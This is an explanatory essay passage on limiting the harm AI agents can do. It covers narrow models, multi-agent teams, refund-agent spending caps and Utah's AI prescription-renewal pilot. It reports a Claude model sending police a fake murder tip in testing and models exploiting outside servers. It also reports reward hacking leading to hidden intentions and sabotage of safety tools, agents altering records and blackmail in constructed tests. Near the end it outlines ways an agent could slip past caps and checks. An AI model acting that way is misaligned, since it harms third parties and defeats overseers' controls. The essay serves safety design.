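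Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026 is better evidence because the company was describing its own models. It disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests. In one test, a model had to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder.

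During a test, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a fake murder tip. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). In other tests, models exploited software flaws on outside servers or worked around restrictions on data.

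A list of forbidden actions must include every harmful one, and this list omitted a common action on the web. A list of permitted actions is safer when incomplete, because any action left off it stays blocked. Anthropic went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

### Can a model itself be made narrow?

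An agent's permissions would matter less if developers could remove the abilities its job does not need. For example, a model that handles refunds could not search a server for passwords if it knew nothing about servers.

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud et al., 2025) identifies two obstacles to building narrow models. The first arises when training one from scratch. In experiments on an artificial task, a network sometimes had to train on a broad range of material to learn one narrow skill. This happened when skills built on one another, as long division builds on subtraction and multiplication. Broad training also taught the simpler skills, which made the harder one much faster to learn.

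The second obstacle is that it is hard to cut a narrow model out of a general one. Developers can prune a neural network by removing some of its parts, but those parts often don't match up with separate skills, so removing an unwanted skill may damage a useful one or leave some of the unwanted skill behind. Michaud and colleagues tested a training method that pushes the wanted skills into the parts that will remain while the network unlearns other skills.

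The first result comes from an artificial task, so it does not show how many real jobs require broad training. AlphaGo became extremely good at Go without learning anything else. A customer service agent probably needs much broader knowledge, since customers can write about almost anything.

Training a general model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave a general-purpose model extra training on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original model did not. The effect disappeared when the examples stated that the user wanted insecure code for a class,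 so the apparent intention behind the code mattered as well as its content.

Anthropic reported a related result in November 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, an experimental model trained on real coding tasks began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. The title of Anthropic's paper attributes this behaviour to reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting flaws in the tasks.

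These two results weaken the idea that a narrow task keeps a system's aims narrow, at least for a model that started out with general abilities. They are not evidence about a system like AlphaGo, which never had broad abilities. For most agents now in use, a company can restrict an agent's permissions much more reliably than its abilities.

### Dividing a job among several agents

Drexler proposed dividing large projects among specialised systems instead of giving them to a single general agent. Recent experiments with teams of AI agents suggest that dividing the work can make the result less safe, even when every agent runs on the same model.

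*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams. In one task, the agents had to build software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

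Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them meant an average cost of at least $1,445, but the budget allowed treatment for only 14 patients. No software could catch 27 and stay within the budget, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

Each team had a manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part of the software. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's, which means it missed about 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models, but only 1 and 5 points for the two least capable models.

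Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams ran the finished software on real data less often than single agents did. When agents in teams found a danger to patients, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it or leave it to another agent. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing such problems accounted for 84% of the gap. Staying within an assigned task is usually good behaviour, but here it left no agent responsible for the software as a whole.

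Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most dependable way to make the team safer was to broaden one agent's task and authority. The manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one coder became responsible for meeting it, with permission to change any file.

The size of the problem depends on the task. When the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

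The coders in this study shared a goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent a different person to serve. In 77 scenarios, the agents had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. *Worse Together* compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could exchange messages.

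| Shared resource | Measure | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for a software release | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In a fourth setting, group orders and bookings, coordinators honoured one person's special request about twice as often as teams did.

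As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent several times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so judging runs by total value alone would have favoured overriding other users.

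Some remedies were simple. In group orders, the agent placing the order had nearly always received the special request, but it often placed the order before reading the message. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without any change. In the clinic, better instructions alone raised Opus 5 teams to 95.3%, above the coordinator. Work can be divided among agents without making the outcome worse, but someone has to design the connections between them.

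The evidence from the disasters had one main gap, the lack of a general system doing the same job as a narrow one, and these studies partly fill it. In both, an agent given the whole job usually did better than several agents each given part of it. But all the agents ran on general-purpose models, so the studies tested the effect of narrowing an agent's assignment and didn't test agents whose abilities were narrow.

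Agents that receive the same information can also crowd into the same choice, as some trading programs may. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) had groups of nine agents choose between services that could complete eight requests in total. Some capacity went unused with all five models tested. With two of the models, less went unused when each agent in a group received a different number than when all nine received the same one. The agents chose each service about as often overall in both cases, but with a shared number, many agents in a group could choose the same service and overload it while another had room.

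### Setting limits for a refund agent

The four-factor model of harm (damage per action, speed, time to stop, and spread) can help identify what to limit when an agent can spend money. For example, a hypothetical online shop's agent handles about 200 refunds on a normal day. About 160 are for $50 or less and average $30, and the other 40 are larger.

At 6 p.m., the agent misreads a product recall as covering everything the shop has ever sold. It starts refunding old orders, ten a minute, at an average of $80 each. Staff notice at 8 a.m., 840 minutes later, after the agent has paid out $672,000. The table adds one limit at a time and keeps the earlier ones.

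| Limit added | What happens overnight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent issues 8,400 refunds | $672,000 |
| A person must approve refunds above $50 | Half the refunds wait, and the rest average $30 | $126,000 |
| At most two refunds a minute | 1,680 refunds go through instead of 4,200 | $50,400 |
| At most $10,000 in any 24 hours without approval | The agent reaches the cap in under three hours | $10,000 |
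| The warehouse must have a record of the returned item | The check blocks 95% of the attempts | $6,300 |
| The agent stops after 50 blocked attempts in an hour | It stops after about 11 minutes | About $80 |
| Money leaves the account 24 hours later | Staff cancel the refunds in the morning | Nothing |

The caps work whatever the cause of the fault. The warehouse check works only against mistakes that involve goods nobody has returned, so the shop should not rely on it alone. The most the agent can lose before anyone reverses a payment is:

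**largest loss = the smaller of (cap per refund × refunds per minute × minutes until someone notices) and (cap on the total)**

With a $50 cap on each refund, an agent issuing two refunds a minute could pay out $84,000 in 840 minutes. If staff are slow to notice, the shop therefore depends on the $10,000 cap on the total to limit its losses.

The shop's payment software has to enforce these limits. Writing them into the agent's instructions is not enough, as PocketOS discovered. Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". The agent's credential should let it request refunds but not change the limits.

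Caps on size and speed do not catch slow faults. Suppose the agent wrongly approves one small refund in ten. The shop loses only $480 a day, and the agent never reaches a cap, but the losses add up to about $175,000 over a year. A person checking 30 randomly chosen small refunds a day would have a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake on the first day. As with Robodebt, the check is useful only if the shop corrects the rule as well as the individual payment.

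### Automated prescriptions in Utah

The shop can also start with strict limits and loosen them as the agent proves reliable. Utah is doing this in a pilot programme that lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

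Doctors check the first 250 prescription renewals before they take effect and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes the first stage as 250 renewals for each class of drug, and says that doctors will later review a random sample of about 10%. The difference matters because 250 renewals spread across all 192 drugs would average only 1.3 per drug, too few to find a problem with any particular one.

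In its first five months, Doctronic's AI prescription refill system in Utah recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. A doctor may also disagree with a renewal that would have done no harm.

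Still, the final stage is a large step. If doctors would continue to reject 9% of the recommended renewals, 90 in every 1,000 would reach a pharmacy when a doctor would have stopped them. A 10% sample would include only about nine of those, so it could reveal a pattern of errors but could not prevent most individual ones.

Even a first stage with no dangerous errors would leave some doubt. If the true rate of dangerous errors were 1.2%, 250 renewals would have about a 5% chance of containing none. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120. A cautious programme would therefore base the size of each stage on how much harm an error could do, and return to full review if the samples got worse.

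Physician groups objected to the pilot when it began, but state officials hope it will reduce costs, prevent gaps in treatment and help rural doctors, who are already short of time (Fortune, 2026). Requiring full review of every renewal can also harm patients, such as those who run out of blood pressure medicine because no doctor is available.

### The price of limits, and agents that plan around them

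The limits also take up staff time and delay refunds. If each of the 40 larger refunds takes three minutes to approve, staff spend two hours a day on them. If refunds triple after Christmas, the small ones come to $14,400 a day, so the agent reaches its $10,000 cap and about 150 customers have to wait for a person. The 24-hour delay also makes every customer wait an extra day for their refund.

People often respond to such drawbacks by removing the safeguard. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it acts, but some programmers let it do more without asking, partly to save time (Fortune (2026)). If an action can be reversed, an undo period is usually better than prior approval because work can continue while people check it. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works this way. An undo period doesn't help when an action can't be reversed, such as when a patient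 has already taken a medicine.

Defenders of narrow AI also object, more basically, that caps and checks are designed for faults that do not adapt. A capable agent trying to exceed its limits could split a $200 refund into four of $50, stay just below the threshold for an automatic stop, or create a false record of a returned item. The shop could add up the refunds for each order, but that would block only the first of these tricks.

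There is some evidence that agents can behave this way. Anthropic has published case studies of misbehaviour in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. In its earlier tests, leading models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the blackmail tests. Results from constructed scenarios do not show how often an agent would misbehave in an ordinary job.

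The $10,000 cap would hold against an agent that plans, whatever it intended, as long as the agent could not change the payment software. The warehouse check and the random reviews would be weaker because they rely on records that the agent might be able to falsify, so the shop should keep those records where the agent can read but not edit them.

The cap depends on the shop's security. If the shop leaves an administrator's password on a server the agent can read, the agent can raise the cap. PocketOS's agent found a powerful credential while trying to fix an ordinary fault, and neither company's account suggests that it was trying to escape control. An agent trying to escape control would search more thoroughly.
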